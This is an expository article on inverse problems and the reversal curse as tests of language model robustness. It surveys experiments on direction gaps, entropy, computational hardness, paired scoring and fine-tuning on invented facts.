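# Inverse problems as a test of whether a language model's ability is robust

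## What an inverse problem is and what it is meant to test

An inverse problem reverses the direction in which people usually follow a relation. The solver might work from an answer back to a missing premise, from the second half of a fact to the first, or from a program's output to an input that would produce it. Researchers use such problems to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that answers a question correctly may have learned a procedure, or only which answers go with which familiar questions. Its score on the familiar questions can be the same in both cases, and reversing the questions is one way to distinguish them.

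A small example comes from Guo, You and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Reversal Mathematical Reasoning Ability for Large Language Models*. Morisette brings 5 apples and 8 oranges. Kael brings twice as many apples and half as many oranges. How many fruits do they have in total? Kael has 10 apples and 4 oranges, so the total is 5 + 8 + 10 + 4 = 27. This is the forward task, the task in its usual direction. To get the inverse task, hide the 8 and give the 27 instead. Morisette now brings 5 apples and some oranges, Kael follows the same rule as before, together they have 27 fruits, and the question is how many oranges Morisette brought. With $x$ for the hidden number,

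$$5 + x + 10 + \frac{x}{2} = 27,$$

so $\frac{3x}{2} = 12$ and $x = 8$.

The story is the same in both versions. Only the roles of two numbers have changed, and everything else has to stay exactly as it was, which is easier to get wrong than it looks. Guo and colleagues had the model GPT-4 write their reversed questions, and the prompt they gave it includes another example: Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and in three years he will be 21. The reversed version puts the brother at 27 in three years and still lists 9 as the answer, though Ann would then have to be 12. (They did check the questions that GPT-4 wrote. It solved each one several times, and they went by hand through those where its answers disagreed.)

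### Functions, inverses and preimages

A function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. With everything except Morisette's oranges held fixed, the fruit story is the function $f(x) = 15 + \frac{3x}{2}$, and $f(8) = 27$. The inverse function maps each output back to its input, so if $f(x) = y$, then $f^{-1}(y) = x$. Here $f^{-1}(y) = \frac{2(y - 15)}{3}$, which takes 27 back to 8. The function $f$ multiplies by 3/2 and then adds 15, while the inverse subtracts 15 and then divides by 3/2. Working backward can mean reversing the operations and also their order, a distinction that Kuzle (2019), in *Design and evaluation of practice-oriented materials fostering students’ development of problem-solving competence*, takes from earlier research on schoolchildren. A round trip means applying a transformation and then its inverse, and checking that the result matches the starting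 point.

Not every function has an inverse. A preimage of an output is any input that the function maps to it, and an output may have several. For example, 3 and −3 are both preimages of 9 under squaring. In the fruit story, hiding the 5 as well as the 8 is enough to create several preimages. The total of 27 then fits ten combinations of whole fruits, from no apples and 18 oranges for Morisette to 9 apples and no oranges.

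An inverse task must either have only one answer or accept any answer that fits. Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) require a single answer in *Fill in the Blank*. Their "backward" problem gives the solver a word problem with one number blanked out, along with the answer to the original, and the solver has to find the unique value of the blank. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a language model try each reversed problem before they use it, and they discard any that the model finds ambiguous or that give away the hidden number. For computer programs, it is often more natural to accept any input that produces the given output, since running the program is enough to check it.

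### Three kinds of inverse task

The simplest kind of inverse problem swaps the two ends of a relation. Suppose a model has seen the fact "A is the father of B". In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a forward question gives A and asks for B, and a reverse question gives B and asks for A. The order of the information determines the direction, so "Who is A's child?" is still a forward question even though it uses a new relation word.

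*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a cleaner, formal version of an inverse problem. The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that need "B is A". In the formal version, a forward relation pairs each of $N$ entities $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with its own $b_i$ from a second set $b_1, \dots, b_N$. The model is trained on the forward pairs only, then is given $b_i$ and asked for $a_i$. Because the pairing is one-to-one, every $b_i$ has exactly one preimage. Real relations are often not one-to-one. For example, a person has one father, who may have four children.

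A test can also ask the model to identify the relation itself. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, show a model a sentence about two entities and offer it three labels: the relation from one entity to the other, the inverse of that relation, and an unrelated one. In some versions they mask the names or replace them with invented ones, so that memorized facts about the entities don't help.

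The fruit problem is a different kind of inverse problem, in which the solver has to recover a missing input. One forward problem can yield several of these. If the 5 is hidden, the solver has to find how many apples Morisette has. If the word "twice" is hidden, the solver has to find how Kael's apples compare with hers. Deb and colleagues count "half" as a quantity they can hide, so the fruit story has at least four inverses with one hidden quantity each, and a solver who can do one of them may not be able to do the others. Simon, Kara and colleagues, in *Categorizing and promoting reversibility of mathematical concepts*, found enough variety in school mathematics to build a typology of the reverses that a single concept can have. A test that uses only one inverse of a problem therefore measures performance on the particular inverse its author picked.

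The least constrained tasks start from a result and ask for premises, a question or a goal. For example, a solver may be told only that the answer is 27 and asked to write a word problem with that answer. Another task might describe Kael coming home with ten apples and four oranges and ask what he had set out to do. He may have meant to double Morisette's apples and halve her oranges, or he may just have wanted ten apples and four oranges. The result fits both goals. Inferring the most plausible explanation of a result is called abduction, and Deb and colleagues describe their blanked-out word problems as a special case of it in which the answer is unique. Grading is harder when the answer isn't unique. A marker can check an invented word problem by solving it and seeing whether the answer is 27, but an inferred goal may have no such check, in which case the marker can only judge which explanation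 is more likely.

### How a language model learns and answers

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model learns to predict each next token from the tokens before it. For a question $x$ with a worked solution $y$, Guo and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

$$\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x; \theta),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the solution's earlier tokens, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Every term in the sum runs from left to right. Guo and colleagues speculate that a model which learns this way picks up the passage from conditions to conclusions and neglects the way back.

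Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its parameters. Information in the prompt, or "in context", does not change them. How to interpret a failure on an inverse test therefore depends on where the model has to get the facts. The prompt for the fruit problem contains every fact needed to solve it, so a failure there cannot come from a fact the model never stored. When the prompt contains only "Who is B's father?", the answer depends entirely on what the model stored in its parameters during training.

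Thinking is text that a model generates to work on a question before answering. Unlike a model that must answer immediately, a model that thinks can write down the equation for Morisette's oranges and solve it line by line, with each line an ordinary forward step.

### Procedure or surface mapping

Inverse problems test the hypothesis that a solver who has the procedure can usually rearrange it. Someone who understands how the 27 came about can set up an equation or undo the steps one at a time. Even without algebra, they can apply the forward procedure to guesses: 6 oranges gives 24, and 8 gives 27. A surface mapping, by contrast, is a learned link from the form of a question to an answer. It can work very well in the practised direction, but it fails when somebody restructures the question, because it contains no information about how the quantities depend on one another.

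The usual measure is the direction gap, which is accuracy on the forward task minus accuracy on the matching inverse task. A model that gets 90 of 100 forward problems right and 70 of their inverses has a gap of 20 percentage points. If the hypothesis holds, models that learned surface mappings should show large gaps and models that learned procedures should show small ones. However, a large gap does not necessarily mean that a model learned a surface mapping, because the inverse task can be inherently harder. In *Exploring the Potential Role of Reversible Reasoning*, Ikram, Purwanto and colleagues (2020) mention students who can compute $f(3)$ from a formula but show a poor grasp of the matching question about the inverse. Their difficulty with the inverse does not show that they had merely memorised $f(3)$.

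A wrong answer can suggest why a model failed. Zhao and colleagues use the term answer anchoring for when a model gives the original problem's answer to a reversed problem, which asks for something else. For example, a model with this error would answer "27" to the question about Morisette's oranges, while an arithmetic slip would more likely give 7 or 9.

More familiar checks of robustness change the numbers or the wording. If Morisette has 6 apples and 10 oranges, the total becomes 33; if the fruits become marbles, it stays at 27. A model that had stored only the answer "27" would fail on the new numbers, so the check is useful. But a model could pass every such variant by storing a recipe that it associates with the shape of the question: add the two numbers, then add double the first and half the second. That recipe would not help with the reversed question. Zhao and colleagues make a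 similar criticism of benchmarks that fill problem templates with new numbers, because these often keep the direction of reasoning and the type of target the same. The recipe could still be called a procedure, though a narrow one, so procedure and surface mapping are probably better seen as ends of a scale than as separate categories.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that models rely on the form of a question, although it does not reverse the problems it tests. It took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days later. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original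 riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred adults showed the opposite pattern, averaging 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. The models' wrong answers to altered riddles nearly always assumed there was a trick.

Fascendini and colleagues tested how well each model remembered the real riddles by giving it the first 40% of each one and having it continue the text. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is what we would expect if the models relied on a surface mapping. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to the literal reading on most of the altered riddles, and all nine models answered without thinking, so the experiment is stronger evidence about quick replies than about what these models can do with time to reason.

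Psychologists had the idea long before language models existed. Jean Piaget (1968), in *Genetic Epistemology*, described the operations of thought as actions that a person can carry out in both directions, so that each action has an inverse that cancels its result. Ramful (2009), in *Reversible Reasoning in Multiplicative Situations*, quotes the Soviet psychologist Vadim Krutetskii, who contrasted two-way mental associations with one-way ones. Krutetskii's method for making a reverse problem, also used in the fruit example, is to keep the subject matter, turn the old unknown into a given, and make one or more of the old givens unknown. Ramful also retells a case from the education researcher Leslie Steffe, in which a girl called Maya saw at once that 12 pennies make six piles of two. When Steffe asked her soon afterwards how many pennies are in six piles of two, she said three.

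## What a gap between the two directions can show

One argument holds that a solver with the procedure could rearrange it to answer the inverse question, so a model that answers only the forward question does not have the procedure. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) make a strong version of this argument for computer programs in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*. They take a model's failure to recover the input from the output as a sign that its forward success was fragile and came from matching templates.

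The argument depends on the often unstated premise that the inverse is no harder than the forward task for a solver who has the procedure. That premise can be false in at least four ways, and each can produce a gap between the two directions in a model that has the forward procedure.

### The inverse may take more steps

Suppose a forward problem takes four steps, its inverse takes eight, and a model gets each step right with probability $p = 0.97$. If its errors are independent and it never corrects one, it completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. That gives $0.97^4 = 88.5\%$ on the forward problem and $0.97^8 = 78.4\%$ on the inverse. The gap is about ten points, even though the model's accuracy per step is the same in both directions.

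The same formula limits how much of a gap extra length can explain. If the inverse takes twice as many steps, a forward accuracy of $q$ implies an inverse accuracy of $q^2$. The gap is then $q - q^2$, which peaks at 25 points when $q$ is 50%. For length alone to explain a drop from 90% forward to 40% on the inverse, the inverse would have to be almost nine times as long. By the same formula, the gap shrinks as models get more reliable. At 99.9% per step, the two accuracies are 99.6% and 99.2%. So if a gap closes in a newer generation of models, those models may simply make fewer errors per step.

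Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out long but easy tasks. The prompt included a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall of facts. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, so the independence assumption was too optimistic. This was partly because models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the context.

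A longer inverse can therefore reduce accuracy more than $p^t$ suggests, at least for models that answer immediately. Models that think did not become more error-prone after their own mistakes, and the thinking version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. If a model like that fails to find the number of Morisette's oranges, a few extra lines of algebra do not adequately explain the failure.

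### Several inputs may fit the output

If an output has $K$ equally likely preimages and the marker accepts only one of them, no solver can expect to score better than $1/K$. When both the 5 and the 8 are missing from the fruit problem, ten combinations fit the total of 27, so even a solver who fully understood the problem would average only 10% on such questions.

Information theory expresses this as conditional entropy. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$, and for $K$ equally likely preimages it equals $\log K$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so ten possible combinations leave $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. The forward task leaves none, because a function has one output for each input. *LEDOM* (2025), which describes a language model that predicts text from right to left, gives the general relation:

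$$H(Y \mid X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(X).$$

When a function maps many inputs to few outputs, the inputs have more entropy than the outputs. The difference equals the uncertainty that remains about the input in the inverse task, when only the output is known. This uncertainty comes from the function, so any solver would face it.

In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) tried to measure how much of the gap remains after subtracting this uncertainty. The data were 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings. Each output had exactly $K$ inputs, where $K$ was 1, 5 or 8. A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text, so lower is better. Even an ideal model has a loss of $\ln K$ on the inverse task, so Sahasrabudhe subtracted $\ln K$ to get the excess loss.

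A small GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters), trained from scratch, had the same excess loss in both directions at $K = 1$. At $K = 5$ its excess loss was 0.91 nats forward and 2.07 on the inverse, a gap of 1.16. At $K = 8$ the gap was 0.90. The corresponding gaps were only 0.22 and 0.11 for a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network that produces all eight characters at once instead of one after another. Sahasrabudhe concludes that left-to-right transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, have more difficulty with inverses than entropy requires.

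That conclusion is less secure than it looks from the numbers. At $K = 5$ the model has 8,000 different strings to write in the forward direction and 40,000 in the inverse, so the inverse also involves more memorising. The perceptron trained on the same data, but for 50 passes instead of 20 and at ten times the learning rate. At $K = 1$ the GPT-2 model was still 3.60 nats above the floor in both directions, so the perfect symmetry there is between two mappings it had only partly learned. When Sahasrabudhe started from a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, the gap fell to 0.06 nats at $K = 5$ and changed sign at $K = 8$. The experiment also had no held-out pairs. Random strings have no procedure to find, so it measures how efficiently a model memorises in each direction, which is only part of what inverse tests are for.

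### The inverse may be hard for anyone to compute

Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, very hard. Much of cryptography relies on this. The inverse is unambiguous here because $K$ is 1, yet a person can understand multiplication without being able to factor a 600-digit number.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, developed this idea into a theory of why one direction of text might be easier to learn. They compared models that predict the next token with otherwise identical models that predict the previous one. In principle the two should do equally well, because the probability of a text factorises either way:

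$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid x_{>i}).$$

Their example is the 81 one-digit multiplications, such as 3 × 4 = 12. A left-to-right reader has $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats of uncertainty about each factor and none about the product. A right-to-left reader who comes to "12" has 1.91 nats of uncertainty about the 2 and 1.10 about the 1. The second factor adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, because four multiplications give 12, and the first factor is then certain. The inverse question is more uncertain than the forward one, but both readers have the same total over the whole line, about 4.4 nats. If two real models have different total losses, one of them must have learned the data less well.

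On real text, Papadopoulos and colleagues found a small but very consistent difference between the two directions. Their main models had 405 million parameters and read 256 tokens at a time. In English the loss was 2.880 left to right and 2.902 right to left, which is 0.76% higher. In French the right-to-left loss was 2.65% higher. Left-to-right loss was also lower in the six other languages of the main comparison. The difference grew with the length of context and, in general, with the size of the model, though the smallest English model did slightly better right to left. Rebuilding the tokens from reversed text did not change the result, so the difference does not come from having built them from forward text.

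They then built a dataset in which they knew the cause. Each line contained two primes below 100,000 and their product, written with its digits reversed. The primes determine the product and the product determines the primes, so each side contains the same 17.64 nats of information. The left-to-right model had a loss of 4.55 nats on the product, which it could in principle have computed exactly. The right-to-left model had a loss of 8.43 nats on the factors. Almost all of that loss was on the larger prime, about which the model had extracted only 0.57 nats of information from the product. Given both the product and the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one with a loss of just 0.02 nats, which shows that it had learned to divide but not to factor.

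Ordinary sentences contain very little factoring, so Papadopoulos and colleagues offer a milder mechanism for ordinary language, based on sparsity. Suppose each output bit is the sum of two neighbouring bits in a row $x_1, \dots, x_m$, so that $y_i = x_{i-1} + x_i$, with $y_1 = x_1$ and $1 + 1 = 0$. Every output depends on at most two inputs. In the other direction, $x_i = y_1 + y_2 + \dots + y_i$, so the last input depends on every output. Inverses of sparse maps are typically denser, and in their experiments models learned sparse maps more easily. They suggest that languages evolved to be sparse in the direction people speak them. This is speculation, and their experiments on artificial bit strings don't test it.

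None of these percentages is a direction gap, because Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two models, each trained in one direction, whereas an inverse test gives one model two questions. The explanation still applies, though. Even when an inverse has a single answer, finding it can take more computation than the forward problem, and a model with limited computation will do worse at it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, assuming that one-way permutations exist. These are one-to-one functions that are quick to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. Let $f$ be such a function on strings of $n$ bits, $X$ a random input and $Y = f(X)$. Let $U$ be, roughly, the uncertainty that remains for a predictor with limited computing time. Predicting the output first and then the input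 gives a total of $U(Y) + U(X \mid Y)$, while the usual order gives $U(X) + U(Y \mid X)$. They proved that the first total exceeds the second by a margin that grows faster than $\log n$. For a predictor with unlimited time, the two totals would be equal. Finzi and colleagues also trained a transformer on Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells from each cell and its two neighbours, and which mathematicians believe is hard to run backward. Over eight updates, the model reached the theoretical minimum loss in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse.

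Ambiguity and computational difficulty often occur together, but multiplication of four-digit numbers makes it possible to separate them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained models from scratch on almost every such equation. Each test question gave two factors and four candidate products, three of them wrong by a single digit. A left-to-right model chose the most probable product given the factors and got 99.8% right. A right-to-left model scored each product by how probable the factors were given that product, and got 59.7% right. Several pairs of factors can have the same product, which leaves an average of 1.49 nats of uncertainty about the factors. Zhang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by giving the model one factor and scoring only the other, which turns the inverse into a division with one answer. Accuracy rose only to 60.9%, so ambiguity accounted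 for about one point of the forty-point gap.

The rest of the gap looks like computational difficulty, but its size also depends on the choice of wrong answers. In a second version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote the equations with the product first and offered four candidate pairs of factors. A model scored 97.8% going from product to factors and 100% in the easy direction, so the gap fell from forty points to two while the arithmetic stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the earlier candidates were harder to tell apart. One wrong digit in a factor usually changes the product by much more than one digit, so a rough check is often enough to reject the pair.

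Maveli and colleagues include a construction showing that there is no limit to how hard an inverse can be, even though they are confident about what a failed inverse means. Let $A$ be any problem, with solution $z = A(x)$. The program $B(x) = (x, z)$ returns the problem together with its solution. $B$ is trivial to undo, because the program $C(x, z) = x$ only has to discard the solution. To invert $C$, a solver is given $x$ and has to produce the $z$ that goes with it, which means solving $A$.

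For example, let $C$ take a number and two proposed factors greater than 1, check that they multiply to the number, and return the number. On the input 91, 7 and 13, it returns 91. Without the check, any two proposed factors would count as a correct inverse. Running $C$ forward takes only multiplication, but running it backward means factoring the number, which is hard when the number is large. $C$ can be built the same way for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and if that problem is undecidable, no algorithm can invert $C$ in every case. Someone who can run $C$ forward but not backward may therefore understand the program completely. Failing to invert a function is evidence about understanding only if the function has a feasible inverse. Maveli and colleagues' benchmark meets this condition because it uses standard compression methods, which all have efficient decoders.

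### The inverse question may be unfamiliar

People write problems that ask for a total far more often than problems that give the total and ask for one of the parts, so a model has had more practice with the forward form. Practice affects accuracy even when two tasks are equally hard. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode than a shift of 13, but 13 is much more common on the internet. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all the others.

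Thinking reduced this effect but didn't remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) repeated the comparison with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to think at length before answering. On a task with acronyms, o1 got 100% on the common variant and 99.9% on the rare one. But it did worse on the rare variant of a harder sorting task, and on ciphers that decoded to less predictable text. Even where accuracy was the same, o1 sometimes used more thinking tokens on the rare variant.

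Unfamiliarity and the surface-mapping hypothesis are only partly competing explanations. A model that can decode text shifted by 13 places but not by 12 has something closer to a surface mapping than to a general procedure. But the cipher result doesn't test direction, since both shifts are the same kind of task. If a model fails an inverse form that is rare, the failure may show that it does badly on rare forms, not that it can't reverse what it knows.

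### Passing the inverse without the forward procedure

Success on the inverse problem is also unreliable evidence that a model has the procedure, because the model may have passed by guess-and-check. In the fruit problem, that means trying numbers of oranges until the total is right. Passing this way is good evidence that a model can run the forward procedure, but no evidence that it can reverse one. Finzi and colleagues saw something similar in a trained model. They hid $h$ bits of a Rule 30 starting row and had the model predict the row four updates later. The computation needed to learn this grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if the model ran all $2^h$ candidates forward and eliminated those that didn't fit. Guess-and-check works well with twenty possible numbers of oranges and hardly at all with a billion, so what we can infer from a pass depends on the size of the search space.

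A solver can also use algebra. Setting up the equation for Morisette's oranges requires understanding how the quantities depend on one another, but the method for solving it is the same for every linear equation. A model may also have practised inverse problems, in which case it could have a surface mapping for them too.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that being good at the inverse task doesn't necessarily make a model good at the forward task. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping round at 11. Each problem replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't fall back on ordinary sums. Evaluation problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Inversion problems gave the operations and the result and asked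 for the starting number. There were two groups of training examples, which both contained both types of problem and differed only in their worked solutions. Solutions in one group always went through the operations in order, using an unknown $x$ where necessary. Solutions in the other always started from the end and undid the operations.

The model that learned to work forward got about 100% on evaluation and 60–65% on inversion. The model that learned to work backward got about 100% on inversion and only 55–60% on evaluation. Both started as the same model and used the same problems, so the method in the worked solutions determined which direction was much stronger. A tester who saw only the second model's inversion score would have concluded that it understood the operations thoroughly. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on longer problems improved each model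 on the type it was already good at and had essentially no effect on the other. A third model, which had seen both methods, got above 95% on both types after the same training, mainly because it learned which method to use for each type.

### Scoring the two directions together

Separate accuracies for the two directions don't show whether a model solves the inverses of the same problems it solves forward. For example, two models could each solve 90 of 100 forward problems and 70 of the 100 matching inverses, but differ in how many problems they solve in both directions.

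| Outcome for a problem and its inverse | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 68 | 60 |
| Only the forward task right | 22 | 30 |
| Only the inverse task right | 2 | 10 |
| Neither right | 8 | 0 |
| Direction gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Inverse accuracy among problems solved forward | 76% | 67% |

Model A almost never solves an inverse without solving the forward problem, as we would expect if the inverse requires the forward procedure and something more. Model B solves the inverse of every problem that it gets wrong forward, which suggests that its two skills are separate or that its answers are partly luck. We can't tell the two models apart from the direction gap alone. If the accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the share of problems with both right can be anything from $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ to $\min(a, b)$, which here means from 60% to 70%. The last row of the table is usually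 the most useful, because it leaves out problems that the model couldn't solve forward.

Real models can get similar scores on two versions of a task while solving different items. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models puzzles about who stands in front of whom, then reworded some premises from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled the order. The question and its answer stayed the same, so these are not inverse tasks, but the scoring problem is identical. GPT-5-mini got 70.0% on the original puzzles and 72.0% on the reworded ones, but it got 278 puzzles right only in the original wording and 314 only in the new one, together about a third of all pairs.

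McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, uses only the pairs on which the two results differ. If direction made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly. Model A's split 22 to 2 and Model B's 30 to 10. Splits at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4 times in 100,000 and 2 times in 1,000, respectively. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which 9 of 20 pairs differ and split 8 to 1, with a probability of about 4%. Small gaps need far more questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two models that differed on 241 questions of one benchmark but whose total scores differed by one question, a gap that would take about 2.4 million questions to confirm. Chance also creates mismatched pairs, since a model may answer the same question differently on two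 attempts. A tester can measure this by giving each forward question twice and comparing the mismatches with those between forward and inverse.

Accepting every valid preimage deals with ambiguity, but it can make the inverse problem too easy. For example, giving two numbers whose product is odd takes less thought than working out whether 7,483 × 219 is odd. A model could therefore do better on this inverse than on the forward task without being good at reversing a computation.

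Testing the other explanations requires matched controls. An inverse that takes eight steps should be compared with a forward problem that also takes eight. In the example at 97% per step, the model would score 78.4% on both, and the gap would vanish. If a model instead got 78% on the long forward problems and 50% on the inverses, length wouldn't explain the difference. To control for computational hardness, the test's author should choose functions with a known, efficient inverse and keep the number of candidates too large for guessing. To control for unfamiliarity, the author can use forward questions in an equally rare form, such as a relation between invented symbols. It also helps to know what the model was trained on, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues easily produced gaps in both directions.

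The model's wrong answers can further narrow the possible causes of the gap. Extra steps, ambiguity and hard computation would all lead to scattered errors, not the answer anchoring that Zhao and colleagues observed. An excess of answer anchoring is therefore better evidence of a surface mapping than the size of the gap is.

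## Experiments that teach made-up facts in one direction

It is hard to find out which directions of a real fact a model was trained on. People write "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" in both orders, often within one article. A model that can name the first woman in space may have been trained on a sentence that puts the description first. A researcher who invents a fact controls every training sentence that states it. If the name comes before the description in all of them, the model can't answer the inverse question by recalling a sentence in the inverse order.

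Using invented facts also rules out several of the other explanations for a direction gap. The researcher can assign each description to exactly one person, so the inverse question has one answer, and questions in both directions require only one act of recall. To check that unfamiliar question forms aren't the cause, the researcher can teach some facts in one order and some in the other, then ask the same kinds of question about both sets.

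### Thirty invented celebrities in each order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the failure its name. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions for people who don't exist. In 30 of the resulting facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order, which made 900 short documents per group. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them and then asked about every fact in both directions, in wordings that the training data did not contain. These are the results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters:

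| Order in training | Given the name, asked for the description | Given the description, asked for the name |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

Each column compares the same type of question. When a prompt gave a description and asked for the name, the model was almost always right about people it had met description first and never right about the others. The question is therefore neither too hard nor too unfamiliar for the model. Only the order of the training sentences differs. (The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because an answer had to match exactly, which is harder with a long description than with a name.)

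An accuracy of zero doesn't rule out partial learning. Training might have made "Daphne Barrington" a hundred times more likely as an answer without making it the most likely one. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random wrong name from the training data, using four sizes of GPT-3 with three runs each. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random wrong one, or roughly 3 in 100,000 for both. None of the twelve runs had a statistically significant difference, and in eleven of them the right name was slightly less likely.

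The probabilities also help answer an objection that Berglund and colleagues raise themselves. Models are trained to predict what people write, not to state what is true, so a model might have inferred "B is A" without ever producing it. But people often write a fact both ways, so a good predictor that has read "A is B" should assign at least a slightly higher probability to "B is A" than before, and GPT-3 did not.

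### Remedies that failed

Berglund and colleagues tried hard to make the effect go away:

- They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3, and 12 on Llama-7b, a model from Meta.
- They tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.
- They included a third group of 30 facts that appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could pick up the pattern.
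- They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each. The small GPT-3 then got 99.9% on the forward task for facts taught description first, and still 0.0% on the inverse in both groups.
- They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters alone and trains a string of numbers placed before the prompt. After this training on Daphne Barrington alone, her description made her name no easier to predict than somebody else's description did.

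In their Experiment 3, they replaced the facts with instructions for answering 1,100 questions, such as answering "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". Each instruction had one version that put the question first ("Answer this question with that answer") and another that put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so the model had many examples of what the instructions meant. For the other 100, it saw only the instruction.

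On those held-out questions, Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first and below 7% when they had put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case probably don't come from reversing the instructions. The answers are related in meaning to their questions, so a model that has learned the answers can sometimes guess which one fits.

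These remedies kept the usual training objective and did not add reversed versions of the tested facts. Larger changes to the training can help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, a different recipe for the training data raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on inverse questions from near zero to 50%.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

The same GPT-3 models could reverse these facts almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave the models three worked examples, then stated a fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction.

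This rules out three explanations for the failure after fine-tuning. The models could understand the sentences, treat "A is B" as a statement that works both ways, and write the unusual names. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, make the logic explicit with four conditions. A tester asks the forward question and the inverse question, each with and without the original fact in the prompt. If a model fails only on the inverse question without the fact, it has stored the fact and can reverse facts, but can't reverse this one from memory. So a model can know how to do an inverse task and still fail because it can't retrieve the fact it needs when given the inverse question.

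GPT-3's prompts were easy, though, because each contained only one new fact and the model could do well by copying the name next to the description. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the entire celebrity training set, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the right name and to three wrong ones after reading the description. The model scored nearly perfectly with the training set in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning.

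A score close to zero is strange on a test where random guessing gets 25%. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had practised producing at the end of a sentence, regardless of the description. The training set contained such names because it presented some other celebrities in both orders, whereas Daphne Barrington's name had only appeared at the start. The score therefore reflects a learned preference for the wrong names as well as a failure to link the description to the right one.

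Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) dealt with that preference in a later experiment, reported in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on 120 of the invented celebrities and also trained it to produce names from the list at random, so that it had practice writing all of them. It still failed on the inverse questions, even with 16 attempts at each. Sixteen different names picked from the list at random would include the right one 13% of the time.

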